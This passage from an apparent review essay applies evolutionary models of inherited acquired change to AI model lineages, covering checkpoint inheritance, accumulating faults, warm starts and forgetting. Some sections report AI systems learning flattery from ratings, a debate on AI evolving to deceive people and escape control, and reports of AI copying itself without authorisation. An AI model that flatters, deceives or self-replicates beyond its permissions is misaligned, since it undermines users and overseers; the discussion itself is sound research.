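An inherited acquired change can hinder genetic evolution by reducing a helpful mutation's advantage. This is easiest to see in a population that is in no danger. Suppose a mutation raises an unadapted individual's number of offspring by 10 percent, from 1.00 to 1.10. If everyone has already inherited a non-genetic change that raises the number to 1.08, the mutation still brings its carrier to 1.10, but its advantage is only about 2 percent. In a large population, a new mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so that chance falls from roughly 20 percent to 4 percent. A mutation that does spread also takes longer. In a population of 10,000, it needs about 465 generations to reach half the population instead of about 97.

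This depends on how much the two changes overlap. If they worked independently, so that an individual with both left 1.08 × 1.10 offspring, the mutation would keep its full advantage.

Slower genetic adaptation doesn't necessarily mean lower fitness. In a population of 10,000 where the useful mutation occurs once in a million births, one that spreads takes about 500 generations on average to appear if its advantage is 10 percent. If an inherited non-genetic change already provides most of the benefit, so that the mutation adds only 2 percent, the wait is about 2,500 generations. The population with the inherited change waits five times as long but is only about a fifth as far below its best possible fitness in the meantime, so the total loss of growth is almost the same. It does better than the other population if conditions change again before the mutation arrives, but worse if it loses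 the non-genetic change before then, because it is also less likely to have the mutation.

Kronholm's simplest model includes both the help and the hindrance. New conditions favour silencing a gene, and individuals in which it stays on have 5 percent lower fitness. Either a methyl mark or a mutation can silence it equally well, at the rates measured in *Arabidopsis*. The model shows two phases, in which the mark spreads first and the mutation slowly replaces it. Putting these rates into the standard equations for a very large population gives the following times:

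| | Marks and mutations | Mutations only |
|---|---|---|
| Generations until the gene is off in half the population | about 105 | about 310 |
| Generations until half the population has the mutation | about 16,500 | about 310 |

With the fast channel, the population adapts three times as fast, but its genes adapt about fifty times more slowly. Once the mark is common, the mutation's only advantage is that it doesn't revert. This advantage is about 0.06 percent per generation, the rate at which marks disappear. In a population of fewer than about a thousand, chance would matter more than this advantage. Less durable marks would delay the mutation less. If marks disappeared ten times as often, the mutation would reach half the population in under 2,000 generations.

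### Why epigenetic mutations can also slow adaptation

In Kronholm's one-gene model, the marks delay the genetic change but still raise fitness sooner. Models with many possible changes allow worse outcomes, but Klironomos, Berg and Collins (2013), in *How epigenetic mutations can affect genetic evolution*, found only the benefit. In their model, the effect of each gene depends on several others, so the fitness landscape has many local peaks. Populations adapted faster and moved more quickly between peaks when they had random heritable epigenetic changes as well as mutations. Well-adapted phenotypes could appear before any genetic change, so a biologist who dated an adaptation from DNA alone might place it long after the environmental change that caused it.

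In *Epigenetic mutations can both help and hinder adaptive evolution*, Kronholm and Collins (2016) simulated asexual populations using Fisher's geometric model. Each individual is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and its fitness increases as it gets closer to an optimal point. Each mutation moves the individual in a random direction. Small steps have an almost even chance of bringing it closer to the optimum, but large ones usually overshoot or go the wrong way. With 25 traits, a step one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum brings the individual closer about 40 percent of the time, while a step eight-tenths as long does so only about 2 percent of the time.

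In one set of runs, populations with 10 new genetic mutations per generation competed against the clock with populations that also had 90 epigenetic ones. The epigenetic changes had a 2 percent chance of reverting in each generation. The populations with both kinds adapted faster, relied on epigenetic changes at first and later lost them. In other runs, epigenetic changes slowed adaptation or left the population with lower fitness. The outcome depended mainly on two properties:

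- **Stability.** Epigenetic changes contributed to adaptation only if their chance of reverting was below 10 percent per generation, so that they lasted more than about ten generations on average.
- **Size of effect.** When epigenetic and genetic mutations were equally common, the epigenetic ones helped only if their effects were smaller.

Competition between lineages probably explains the second result. In an asexual population, a lineage with a useful epigenetic change can displace one with an equally useful mutation, then lose that change when it reverts. Small epigenetic changes are less likely to displace useful mutations. They also allow fine adjustments near the optimum, where most genetic mutations are too large to help.

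Kronholm expects the effects of epigenetic mutations to be a subset of those of genetic ones. Both can change how active a gene is, but only genetic mutations can alter the structure of a protein or duplicate a gene. Nobody has measured how the effects of the two kinds are distributed, however, so it remains unclear whether epigenetic changes help or hinder adaptation in real organisms.

### Genes that lose their effect

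Day and Bonduriansky describe another kind of hindrance, in which the fast channel doesn't supply any benefit but switches a useful gene off. Methylation normally silences a certain gene in everyone. A new version, A, raises fitness by *s* in individuals with two copies, but only when it is unmethylated. An unmethylated copy stays that way in the next generation with probability τ. A takes over the population only if

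(1 + *s*/2) τ > 1.

If A doubles fitness (*s* = 1), it takes over if methylation returns in less than a third of cases. If *s* is 0.1, the limit is 5 percent. Above the limit, A spreads for a while and then stops, because every copy is methylated and has no effect. The population then looks uniform but contains hidden genetic variation, which could reappear if an environmental shock removed the methylation. Below the limit, everyone eventually has A, but some don't benefit because their copies are methylated.

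Silencing can also hide harmful mutations. Chen, Sepers and colleagues (2026) discuss the consequences for fitness, evolution and conservation in *The interplay between epigenetic mechanisms and deleterious mutations*. If silencing reduces the harm a mutation does from 10 percent to 2 percent, selection removes it a fifth as fast and it becomes about five times as common. If the silencing later fails, about five times as many individuals suffer the full harm.

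A gene can also lose its influence when offspring inherit its products separately. In another of Day and Bonduriansky's models, a gene produces RNA molecules that determine the phenotype, and offspring inherit their parent's RNA with probability τ, whatever version of the gene they have. Otherwise they produce the RNA that matches their own version. If τ is close to 1, the useful RNA spreads quickly, but the gene version that produces it spreads very slowly, because individuals with that version are hardly more likely than others to have the phenotype. A small population could lose that version by chance and keep the phenotype. The new phenotype spreads most slowly at first when τ is intermediate, because selection on the gene is weak and the RNA isn't inherited reliably enough to spread by itself.

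Such separation occurs in the worm *C. elegans*. *Extended Heredity & the Extended Synthesis*, a talk by Day and Bonduriansky, describes worms that live longer because of a mutation in the gene *wdr-5*. Their descendants also live longer for several generations, even those that inherit only the normal version of the gene.

### Making a new mutation useful

A fast change can also reverse the direction of selection, making a harmful mutation useful. Most people's distant ancestors stopped producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. A mutation that keeps production going brings little benefit to adults who don't drink milk, but it spread once some populations kept cattle and passed on the habit of drinking milk.

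Day and Bonduriansky model this with a penalty *s* for having either the mutation or the habit alone and a benefit for having both. Children copy their parent's habit with probability τ. Those who don't either work out which habit suits their genes, with probability λ, or adopt one from the wider population. Faithful copying helps the pair spread if λ is below *s*/(2 + *s*), which is 20 percent for *s* = 0.5. If λ is higher, faithful copying hinders the spread because it keeps children from finding the habit that suits them. The pair spreads most easily when children rarely copy their parents and are good at working out which habit suits their genes.

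The fast channel can also help a population move from one fitness peak to another. Bonduriansky and colleagues explain that heritable variation around the current peak may put a few individuals close to a better one. Selection then increases their numbers, and mutations that suit the new peak become useful. The 2025 preprint *Epigenetic variation can promote adaptation by smoothing rugged fitness landscapes* models epigenetic changes and mutations together on landscapes with several peaks. As its title indicates, it supports Klironomos and colleagues' conclusion.

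### Experiments with algae and aphids

Kronholm and his colleagues tested whether epigenetic variation contributes to adaptation in the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They started from a single clone, so the populations had no genetic variation at first, and let them evolve for about 200 generations in high salt, high carbon dioxide or low phosphate. Some populations also received chemicals that remove methyl marks or interfere with another type of epigenetic mark.

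The untreated populations adapted the most in high salt and in high carbon dioxide. In high carbon dioxide their growth rate fell, but Kronholm counts the fall as adaptation because several earlier experiments found the same response in different species of algae. In low phosphate, the chemicals made no difference, but many populations died out.

Treated populations of algae went through as many generations as untreated ones, which suggests that the chemicals did not poison them. Some of the chemicals also cause mutations, but this should have sped up adaptation in high salt, where a shortage of mutations limits it. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that epigenetic changes help in the short term. It is weaker evidence that inheriting them helps, because the chemicals also disturb gene activity within a cell's own lifetime. The experiment's 200 generations are far too few to observe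 the long delay in genetic change that Kronholm's simple model predicts. Stajic's yeast results are at least consistent with slow replacement, since mutants only partly displaced the switchers under constant exposure to the drug.

Lind and Spagopoulou describe a similar experiment by Sentis and colleagues with a single clone of pea aphids. At first, exposure to ladybirds, which eat aphids, changed how many winged young the aphids produced. Under constant exposure, this response weakened over the generations, possibly because a reversible epigenetic mechanism had evolved. The experiment suggests that a population can evolve with almost no genetic variation, but it doesn't show whether genetic changes would later have replaced any epigenetic ones.

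### The case for scepticism

Day and Bonduriansky, who have done much to develop the theory of non-genetic inheritance, concede in their talk that biologists still lack good examples of adaptations that depend on it, apart from human culture. A convincing example would need a trait that varies between individuals, passes to offspring without a genetic difference, and affects survival or reproduction. They conclude that non-genetic inheritance certainly exists, but that its role in adaptation is not yet known.

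They separate this from a more ambitious claim, that natural selection is not the only source of adaptation. Laland and colleagues argued in 2015 that processes of development also produce it. Charlesworth and colleagues replied in 2017 that changes in gene frequency through selection are "the only credible process underlying the evolution of adaptive organismal traits". Day and Bonduriansky restate the dispute with the Price equation, using fitness itself as the trait. Average fitness then changes by

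Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(Δ*w*),

where Var(*w*)/*w̄* is the selection term, which can't be negative, and E(Δ*w*) is the transmission term. The claim that development itself generates adaptation requires the transmission term to be positive, or at least less negative than random changes would make it. It clearly can be positive in simulated robots that inherit what their parents learned. For organisms in nature, Day and Bonduriansky consider the matter unsettled, and note that biologists haven't even agreed on a definition of adaptive variation.

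Danchin, Pocheville and colleagues (2018), in *Epigenetically facilitated mutational assimilation*, reply to the sceptics with a long table of cases. Heritable methylation of a single gene gives some toadflax plants an unusual flower shape. In *C. elegans*, some environmental effects have lasted 80 generations. Mice on a high-fat diet pass on metabolic disorders through RNA in their sperm. These cases show that the inheritance is real and sometimes long-lasting, but few involve an adaptation and several are plainly harmful, so they don't answer Day and Bonduriansky's objection.

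Few biologists have studied how epigenetics affects evolution. Burggren searched a database with nearly 50,000 papers on epigenetics and found that just over 1 percent mentioned evolution in the title or abstract. The database is mainly medical, which lowers the figure, but Bonduriansky and colleagues note that few experiments have examined ecologically important traits under realistic conditions.

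Danchin and colleagues also propose that epigenetic marks could speed up genetic change directly. These marks can make DNA more likely to mutate, so a mark that lasts for many generations might raise the chance of a permanent mutation at the same place. In the example where a mutation's advantage drops from 10 to 2 percent, the mutation rate would have to rise fivefold to offset the weaker selection. The extra mutations would also have to produce the same trait as the mark, and most changes to a gene do not. According to Burggren, the evidence that any complex epigenetic trait has become permanent in this way is incomplete.

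## What the models predict for AI lineages

Biologists still disagree about how much the inheritance of acquired changes contributes to adaptation in nature, but it clearly happens in AI lineages, because developers copy a model's weights and train the copy further. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which three lineages of small language models started from one base model. Each child inherited its parent's adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds what training has added. Training on a new skill then changed the adapter, and the next child inherited the changed version. The paper describes this as the inheritance Lamarck proposed and notes that a weight file makes it trivial.

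### Translating the terms

The models' terms have fairly direct counterparts in AI development:

| Term in the models | Counterpart in an AI lineage |
|---|---|
| Generation | One release or update |
| Genotype | The weights from which a model's training starts |
| Phenotype | The trained model's behaviour |
| Acquired change | The change in weights from training on deployment data |
| Transmission share, *q* | How much of that change the successor starts with |
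| Reset share, *r* | How much of the accumulated change developers discard |
| Environment | The users, tasks and grading that the successor will meet |
| Damage | Any unwanted trait that a model picks up on the way |

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers. Its developers began with a general-purpose base model, whose weights are *B*. They trained it on conversations with customers, which changed the weights to *D*. The successor can start from

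*B* + *q*(*D* − *B*).

At *q* = 1, the next model starts from the deployed checkpoint, with everything the assistant learned and every fault it picked up. At *q* = 0, it starts from the base model. Developers can choose an intermediate value by averaging the two sets of weights. But behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so half the weight change may bring much more or much less than half the skill.

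In Lo and Zhao's rule for inherited learning, each generation closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the optimum. They compare this to training that moves an AI system toward the behaviour its objective rewards. That behaviour may differ from what users need. If customers rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the assistant more flattering, and a successor built from that assistant's checkpoint starts out that way.

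*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly different mapping, in which the organism is a whole trained model, with its weights frozen at deployment, and training is the organism's development. This hardly changes the predictions, because a successor that starts from the checkpoint still inherits what its parent acquired during development. But it does highlight that a model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from its users until developers train on records of its use.

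Starting again from the base model doesn't stop all inheritance, because a successor can inherit through data. If developers train the base model on the shop's old conversations again, the successor can relearn the skills and the flattery. *Instrumental succession* compares even pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, to Lamarckian inheritance, because the model absorbs common ways of writing. By the same reasoning, a new base model can pick up habits from older models if its training text contains their output. Developers can filter text before reusing it, which is much easier than removing one habit from a set of weights.

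### Five predictions

Each prediction compares a successor trained from the deployed checkpoint with one trained from the base model. Both successors get the same new data and the same amount of new training.

1. While tasks stay similar, the successor from the checkpoint reaches a given standard with less training. In the earlier ten-unit example, each round of training closes 20 percent of the remaining gap. After one new round, a successor from the base model is still 8 units from the optimum, while one from a checkpoint with ten earlier rounds is 0.9 units away. Developers could remove the difference by giving the base model eleven rounds, an option that animals with short lives don't have. The prediction is therefore about the cost of training more than about final quality. It is wrong if both successors need the same amount of new training.

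2. When new demands contradict old ones and the model cannot tell which apply, the successor from the checkpoint does worse at first. Suppose the shop used to give refunds without a receipt and now refuses them. The longer the old model trained under the old policy, the worse its successor should do. The loss should also be larger if the successor learns only from grades on its own answers, because it has to produce a refusal before a grader can reward one. If it refuses 0.4 percent of the time and gives eight answers to each request, only about 3 percent of requests produce a refusal to reward. For a base model that refuses half the time, more than 99 percent do. The prediction is wrong if the successor from the checkpoint does just as well from the start, or if longer training under the old policy makes no difference.

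3. If the context reliably shows which demands apply, the advantage of the checkpoint returns. The shop could include its current policy in the text that the model receives with each request. The robots of de Bruin and colleagues needed a few generations to make good use of their sensor. A language model should need less time, since it can already follow written instructions. However, if the policy text never changed during earlier training, the model may have learned a fixed habit and ignore the text. The prediction is wrong if the successor from the checkpoint still does worse after its lineage has trained under both policies with accurate policy text.

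4. Over many releases with similar tasks, the gain from each inherited round of training shrinks while faults keep accumulating, until a fresh start does better. This applies only to faults that further training doesn't correct. If the shop grades accuracy, training will correct wrong prices, but it may leave or even strengthen the flattery. The faults that accumulate should therefore be mostly those that grading misses or rewards. The prediction is wrong if independent tests find no increase in faults over many releases, or if the increase is just as large when every release starts from the base model.

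5. Developers put less effort into repairing a base model if later training hides its faults. The base model is the slow channel of inheritance here, and later training is the fast one. Suppose a fault causes bad advice in 10 percent of conversations on some topic, and later training reduces this to 2 percent. Repairing the base model would then prevent only a fifth as many failures, although the full 10 percent could return if someone else's training removed the protection. The prediction is wrong if developers repair hidden faults as often as visible ones that are equally serious in the base model.

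### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can train a new model from any saved checkpoint, whereas animals cannot have offspring with an ancestor's exact genotype once the lineage has changed. In the earlier example with permanent damage, developers could start every later successor from the generation 14 checkpoint and keep the peak balance of 8.16.

To do this, they would need to know which checkpoint was the best, and tests may not reveal the damage. An alternative that requires no tests is to go back to the base model on a fixed schedule. With the numbers from the same example, successors start with the following on average:

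| Releases between returns to the base model | Inherited gain | Inherited damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.54 | 0.45 | 5.09 |
| 30 | 8.34 | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| 100 | 9.50 | 4.95 | 4.55 |

The best interval between returns is about 31 releases, which gives an average of 6.89. Erasing a constant share of all changes in every generation gives at most 6.0. The main drawback is that the first release after each return starts with no gains. Developers could give that release extra training, or keep the old model in use until the new one catches up.

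Saved checkpoints also let developers avoid some losses from contradictory demands. If the shop returns to its old refund policy, developers can start from the last checkpoint trained under it. This doesn't help if the shop has never had the policy before, or if nobody notices that the old behaviour has become wrong.

Being able to return to an earlier checkpoint doesn't change the prediction of faster gains, but it gives companies some control over the accumulation of faults and some of the losses from reversals. A company that always trains from its latest checkpoint should still experience both.

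### A few lineages instead of a population

In most of the biological models, many individuals compete in each generation, but an AI company may maintain only a few lineages. With a single lineage, the selection term in the Price equation is zero and all change comes through the transmission term. The experiment in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* comes close to this case, since it ran for six generations without removing any lineage.

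The predictions about faster gains, contradictory demands and context hold despite this difference, because the worked examples behind them didn't include selection. Faults should accumulate faster than in a population, because no competitors with fewer faults can replace a faulty lineage. Results that depend on large numbers of competitors, such as the best rate of random switching, don't apply.

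The prediction about neglected base models is the weakest of the five because it depends on how developers decide what to repair rather than on weaker selection. Developers may repair a hidden fault because they expect someone to expose it later.

An AI lineage also doesn't have to deteriorate through copying errors. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can set its mutation rate to zero. If so, inherited damage in AI comes mainly from training and other deliberate changes. The paper concludes that a language model can evolve in the Darwinian sense, but that large, capable models aren't on this path. It suggests that a lineage that inherits acquired traits would instead be an example of "Lamarckian self-modification".

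Developers can mix lineages by merging the weights of several models. This might combine the undamaged parts of each, as interbreeding does, but it cannot remove a fault that all the models inherited from the same base. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* also reports that in earlier research, when developers repeatedly recombined a fixed set of parents, progress stopped as the models became alike. When they merged a long series of separately trained models into one, the merged model got worse unless a similarity check controlled the merging.

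### When deployment changes the environment

In nearly all the biological models, the environment changes regardless of what the population does. But a deployed AI model changes its own environment because people adapt to it. Customers learn which wording works, and programmers write software that expects answers in a certain format. As a result, the successor's conditions resemble its parent's more closely, which favours starting from the parent's checkpoint even if the old behaviour was no better than the alternatives. To test for real gains in skill, researchers would need tasks written before the first model's release.

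Adaptation by users can also make inheritance harmful. If customers discover a phrase that reliably gets them an undeserved refund, a successor trained from the checkpoint is more likely to share the weakness than one trained from the base model. The shop's tasks and policies haven't changed, but behaviour that used to be harmless now loses money. The prediction of faster gains therefore applies only if few users are trying to exploit the model.

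If developers use a deployed model to grade its successor's answers, the grader may accept faults that both models have. Faults would then be more likely to accumulate, as the evolutionary models predict, and developers would need to test with an unrelated grader to detect them.

### Domesticated or feral AI

Developers also choose which model to build on, and can consider future needs when they do. How much control this gives them has recently been disputed. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in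 an open environment and people lose control.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper gives Lamarckian inheritance as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. It describes this as writing learned improvements back into a heritable form, and adds that adapters, merged models and inherited weights let systems keep and recombine useful changes. The population-genetic models support the claim about speed, except where demands often reverse without a signal.

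Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't reduce human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive people and escape. Müller and colleagues add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for traits that help AI evade that control.

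The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagreed in a commentary that the same journal published in July, and he argues the point at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry considers present AI domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and cooperative systems. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, selects new versions mainly by coding tests that people chose. He also points out that decades of selection for better play haven't made chess programs harder to control.

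Müller and colleagues objected that many people copy and modify models with public weights, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that these people are still acting as breeders, like the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced the traditional crops and breeds. He accepts that AI systems that reproduce without supervision could be dangerous and supports banning their release.

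In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that until recently all breeders selected animals this way, without understanding their genes. That history is only partly reassuring, because breeders of pedigree dogs got the looks they wanted but unintentionally spread hereditary diseases along with them.

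How many rare faults build up depends on how much developers test. Suppose each release adds one new fault that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of revealing a given fault. If developers repair every fault they find and lose no skills doing so, testing works like a reset share of about 0.1 that applies only to damage. In the long run, each successor inherits an average of about 9.5 undetected faults, or about 0.6 if the test covers 100,000 conversations.

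Foresight therefore limits how many faults that tests can find will accumulate, but rare faults can still build up. It should also reduce losses from contradictory demands, because developers who know about a policy change can start from a different checkpoint or add a signal. The prediction of faster gains still holds, and it gives developers who understand it a reason to choose the checkpoint when they expect tasks to stay similar.

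Neither side's argument depends only on Lamarckian inheritance. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. An exact copy of a frozen model has the same weights as the original, so such a lineage would also need a way to train or otherwise change itself before it could pass on learned improvements.

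In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to existing checks on AI systems. Two natural measures for such an assessment would be the share of acquired changes that successors inherit and the share that developers erase.

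### Family trees of public models

Lineages of public models are much larger than those in any experiment. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and uses the descriptions developers posted to trace which models came from which. Most of the large families have one base model with many direct descendants, but some lines reach nearly 40 generations.

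One family, based on a language model from IBM, has 147 members in five generations. The base model has 18 children, five made by further training and 13 by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both were made by further training. Quantization involves no new learning and may slightly damage the model, so a count of generations can overstate how many rounds of training a lineage has had.

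Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions of related models. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parents and children. Suppose a parent has 100 features and each of its two children differs from it in ten. If the changes are random, the siblings differ from each other in nearly 20 features. If the siblings share eight of their ten changes, they differ in only four.

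This pattern means that changes tend to go in the same direction, as they do when parents learn similar things in similar conditions. But it is weak evidence of inherited learning, because the researchers compared labels and documentation instead of weights or behaviour. Siblings may look alike just because their developers used the same software to fill in the descriptions.

Individual labels changed in consistent directions too. The licence differed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, often becoming more permissive, and the listed task changed in 23 percent. Descendants usually listed fewer languages than their ancestors, with a strong drift toward listing only English. Training on a narrow task could explain this if it damaged other skills, but developers may just have stopped listing languages that the models could still handle.

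A child model's documentation was also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30 percent of derived models had text saying that software had generated it. Developers who build on a model several generations into a lineage may therefore know little about what its ancestors learned, which makes it harder to choose parents with foresight and to notice inherited faults.

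## What experiments on continued training show

Researchers do not yet seem to have directly compared models that are each trained from the previous deployed checkpoint with models that are each trained from the original base model. The evidence on the five predictions comes from companies that keep retraining a product, laboratory studies of continued training, and accounts of updates that went wrong. Some of this evidence tests part of a prediction, but much of it comes from situations that only resemble the one the prediction describes.

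### Gains from frequent retraining

The code editor company Cursor retrains its models on users' behaviour unusually often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so the model learns to suggest nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

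Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. The improvement therefore came mainly from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

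Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In trials comparing versions on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent.

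These results show that a lineage can keep improving while inheriting what earlier versions learned from users. They don't test the prediction that inheritance speeds up gains, because Cursor published no comparison with a base model trained on the same new data. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built its next major version from a base model, Kimi K2.5, rather than from Composer 1.5. Anything Composer 1.5 had learned from users could therefore reach the new model only through data or changes to the training method.

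An experiment in the same report comes closer to the prediction. Cursor trained a smaller model on code for three different lengths of time, then gave each version a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and an identical run of reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted the text better before the reinforcement learning earned more reward after it. Earlier training on similar material therefore made later training more productive, although that material was a collection of code and not a record of the model's own use.

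Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, provide a partial test. They used reinforcement learning to train large models that control robots from written instructions, one task after another. In one condition, they trained the same adapter on each task in turn. In another, they trained separate weights for each task, so earlier tasks could neither help nor hinder later ones, much as when every successor starts from the base model.

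| Set of tasks | Success before training | One adapter for all tasks | Separate weights for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 56.9% | 81.2% | 79.6% |
| Different objects | 55.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Long tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% | 88.4% |

The shared adapter did better on all three sets, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, with standard errors of up to 0.9. The prediction is about how much training it takes to reach a given standard, but these figures measure success after a fixed amount of training, so a saving in training time might not show up in them.

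### The warm-start problem

Older experiments with image classifiers complicate the prediction. They tested warm starts, in which a network begins training from the weights of an earlier one. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) trained networks on half of a data set until they stopped improving, then on the whole set, and compared them with networks trained on the whole set from random weights.

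Warm-started and freshly started networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started ones usually did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network trained with the Adam optimiser scored 74.4 percent after a warm start and 78.0 percent after a fresh one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 35.0 and 41.4 percent. On an easier set of house-number images, the scores differed by 0.1 percentage points. When images arrived in batches of 1,000, warm starts saved a lot of training time, but the accuracy gap widened as more images arrived.

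The two halves of the data were random samples from the same collection, so nothing the networks had learned was out of date, and the models of switching environments don't explain this loss. A few passes through the first half were enough to cause it. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. At some settings, warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train and ended up with weights that had little in common with those they had inherited.

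The prediction of faster gains holds here for speed but not for final quality. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI lineages, because a fresh start in these experiments meant random weights, while a company that returns to a base model keeps all of that model's initial training. Ash and Adams note that their findings don't contradict the well-known benefits of pre-training when later data are scarce.

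"On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" also describes a simple remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every inherited weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. With λ = 0.6, this removes 40 percent of each weight, which resembles a reset share of 0.4 combined with mutation. In several settings, the method closed the accuracy gap with a fresh start while still training faster. The network loses less of its behaviour than the 40 percent suggests. In some simple networks, shrinking all the weights lowers the network's confidence in its preferred answer without changing that answer.

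### How much old behaviour survives new training

The second prediction is that old behaviour hinders adaptation when new demands contradict it. Most experiments measure the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier skills. Forgetting still matters because it works like a reset share that training imposes. A model that forgets easily keeps fewer of its ancestors' skills but also has less to unlearn.

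Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. This distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 percent in the language models.

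Reinforcement learning moves a model less because it trains on the model's own answers. It can make an answer more likely only if the model already gives it sometimes, whereas supervised examples can teach the model answers it would almost never have given. In the image experiment, the researchers also worked out which correct labels would require the least movement, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen language models, and attributed it to training on the model's own answers.

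Hu's robots lost less than 2 percentage points on earlier tasks when trained with reinforcement learning, and they still retained most of what they had learned in a sequence of 30 tasks. With supervised training on the spatial tasks, final success dropped from 81.2 to 29.9 percent. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, because success also fell sharply when the researchers used a much smaller network or trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

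Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings. In one comparison on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by about 1 percentage point but kept performance on older skills 9.3 points higher. In the case where Chen's group had found the most forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with different settings matched reinforcement learning with essentially no loss. Joshi and colleagues also trained one model on science, tool use and bar-exam questions in turn, without catastrophic forgetting.

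The training method still mattered on the bar exam. Supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older skills, while a method that trained the model on its own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found a gap in a smaller model, even after trying dozens of settings for each method. Gentle supervised training can therefore preserve much of what a model inherits, but it doesn't always match training on the model's own answers.

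### When old behaviour is wrong

A method that preserves old behaviour is useful only while that behaviour is worth keeping. If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, it should be slow to correct a strong habit. The robots that had to reverse direction without a sensor showed this problem, and a small experiment with image classifiers suggests the same problem.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first trained networks on handwritten digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. In the main condition, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, judging from the frequencies. These pretrained networks, and others that started from random weights, then learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The researchers measured coverage, the share of images that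 a network identifies correctly at least once in several attempts. Coverage eventually shrank in the pretrained networks but not in the others. The more uneven the pretraining had been, the longer a network took to learn the rare digits.

A network that has learned to favour common digits probably has few chances to earn a reward for a rare one, like the shop assistant that almost never refuses a refund. This supports the mechanism behind the prediction, but the experiment didn't reverse any demands. The correct answer for each digit was the same in both stages, and the networks had only seen too few examples of some digits.

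In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reversed the demands on a language model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. Each training question had both a safe and a harmful answer, and nothing in the question indicated which one the trainers wanted. They then tested for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated topics, by asking the model eight harmless questions unrelated to the training and counting harmful answers.

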